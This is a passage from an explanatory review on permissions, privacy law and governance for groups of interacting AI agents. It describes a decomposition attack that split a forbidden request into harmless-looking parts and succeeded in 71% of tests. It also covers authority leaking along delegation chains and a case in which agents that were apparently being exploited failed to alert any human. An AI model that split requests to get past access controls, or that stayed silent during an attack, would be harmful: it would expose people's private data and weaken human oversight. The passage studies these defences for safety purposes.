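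Minimisation conflicts with the pooled defence that Patil and colleagues tested, in which agents judge questions better because they know what the others have said. It also doesn't help when the agents need every fragment for their work, as the pharmacy's orders agent needs the orders.

### Authority passed along a chain

Agents increasingly hand tasks to each other, and permissions have to follow those tasks. Tallam gives the example of an analyst who asks for a summary of liabilities that might change a company's value. A coordinating agent divides the request into three searches, for financial records, legal annexes and a committee's memo. The agent that searches is allowed to open the first two but not the memo, which is in a restricted workspace. Another agent combines what it receives into the summary.

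If the coordinator lends the search agent all of its own access, the memo may leak, but without that access the summary omits a liability that could decide the deal. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but one that looks complete could be worse than none. So the system has to report that information was withheld, along with what it found.

One proposal that Tallam describes gives each agent a digital pass that records everyone who has held it. An agent can narrow the pass's permissions before handing it on, but can't widen them. Checking a pass takes about 0.05 milliseconds, and in tests the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Another proposal makes passes expire after a set number of uses instead of a set time. If a manager cancels a timed pass with a minute left, an agent that makes 30 requests a second could still make 1,800 before it expires. If the pass instead needs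 renewal after 20 requests, the agent can make at most 20. Tallam reports that counting uses cut unauthorised operations by a factor of 120. A hundred agents with separate passes could still make 2,000 requests, so a group would need a shared count.

Ordinary bugs can defeat these protections even without an attacker. Tallam describes a business platform that was supposed to limit each user's access to a particular workspace. When the software failed to set that limit, it let the user continue with wider access instead of stopping.

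Even perfect passes do not determine whether the coordinator may combine the results it receives, and this problem remains unsolved in general. Tallam cites an attack that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios.

A general solution would have to work out what a particular person could infer from a set of results. That depends on what the person already knows, which no access system records. Brewer and Nash faced the same limit in 1989, so they considered only what a user had previously opened on the computer. Rules against known dangerous combinations help, but they can't cover combinations nobody has thought of.

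### What the law requires

Privacy law already applies to groups of agents as well as to each agent, because its duties fall on organisations. Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to design data protection into its systems from the start. By default, the organisation may process only the personal data that each specific purpose requires. This limit covers how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. If a company's agents together processed far more data than the purpose required, the company could hardly defend itself by showing that each agent had stayed within its permissions.

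The article lets organisations take cost and the state of the art into account, so a company might argue that it can't yet be expected to solve the problem of combined results. It would have a much weaker argument for failing to mask unneeded details in messages.

The privacy rule under HIPAA, a US health law, has a similar "minimum necessary" standard. Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors must make reasonable efforts to limit health information to what a purpose requires, and must identify which kinds of staff need which kinds of data. The standard doesn't apply when a provider receives information to treat a patient, so a clinic could send a full record to a specialist more easily than to an agent that only handles bills.

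Neither law was written with interacting agents in mind, and both leave the technical details open. In May 2026, Tallam wrote that the general risk frameworks from the American standards agency NIST and the International Organization for Standardization acknowledge new problems with AI permissions, but leave the specifics to standards that did not yet exist for groups of agents. Industry has protocols that let agents exchange messages, but Sifakis (2026) points out in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a protocol provides a channel without making what happens over it reliable.

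### Governing the agents or their surroundings

Some researchers doubt that making each agent safe is enough, so they want to regulate the environment in which agents meet. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, compares agents to a hundred fishing boats that are warned about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten return with a catch, and fewer captains will heed the next warning. Agents with good values may likewise lose out to agents without them, and no environment will contain only agents with good values. Even if one did, the group could still behave badly. Laws and reputations make restraint worthwhile for people, and Bariach and Law want to invest as seriously in creating such conditions for agents as in training them.

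An essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls for neutral test environments where models from different companies can interact, because no framework requires or enables companies to test these interactions together. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems that trace an action to an agent and its user, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm.

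In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) proposes dividing the powers among several institutions, as financial markets do, so that people harmed by an outcome can reach someone able to correct it. These people may not notice the harm themselves. Baronchelli cites an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $38 with a weaker agent and $65 with a stronger one, but people with weaker agents rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did.

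Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. Such a ban would have prevented a message board with 1,200 users, but it wouldn't have protected Maria Lopez, because three agents were enough to expose her secret.

The opposing view is that making individual agents safer still matters most. Sifakis partly supports this by calling unreliable components one of the main obstacles to autonomous systems, and Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential and unsolved. The Hugging Face attack also supports it, because any one of the agents could have tried to alert a human. If each of 1,200 agents had tried with an independent probability of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one attempt would have been about 70%. At one in a hundred, an attempt would have been practically certain.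 Most of the agents ran on the same model, so their choices were far from independent, but for the same reason, training that model better could have changed nearly all of them.

Making each agent more honest and careful would help much less when the danger comes from combined data. The pharmacy's three agents each answer a reasonable question truthfully. A perfectly honest and careful agent in place of any one of them might do the same, because it would need to know what the other two had said to see the danger.
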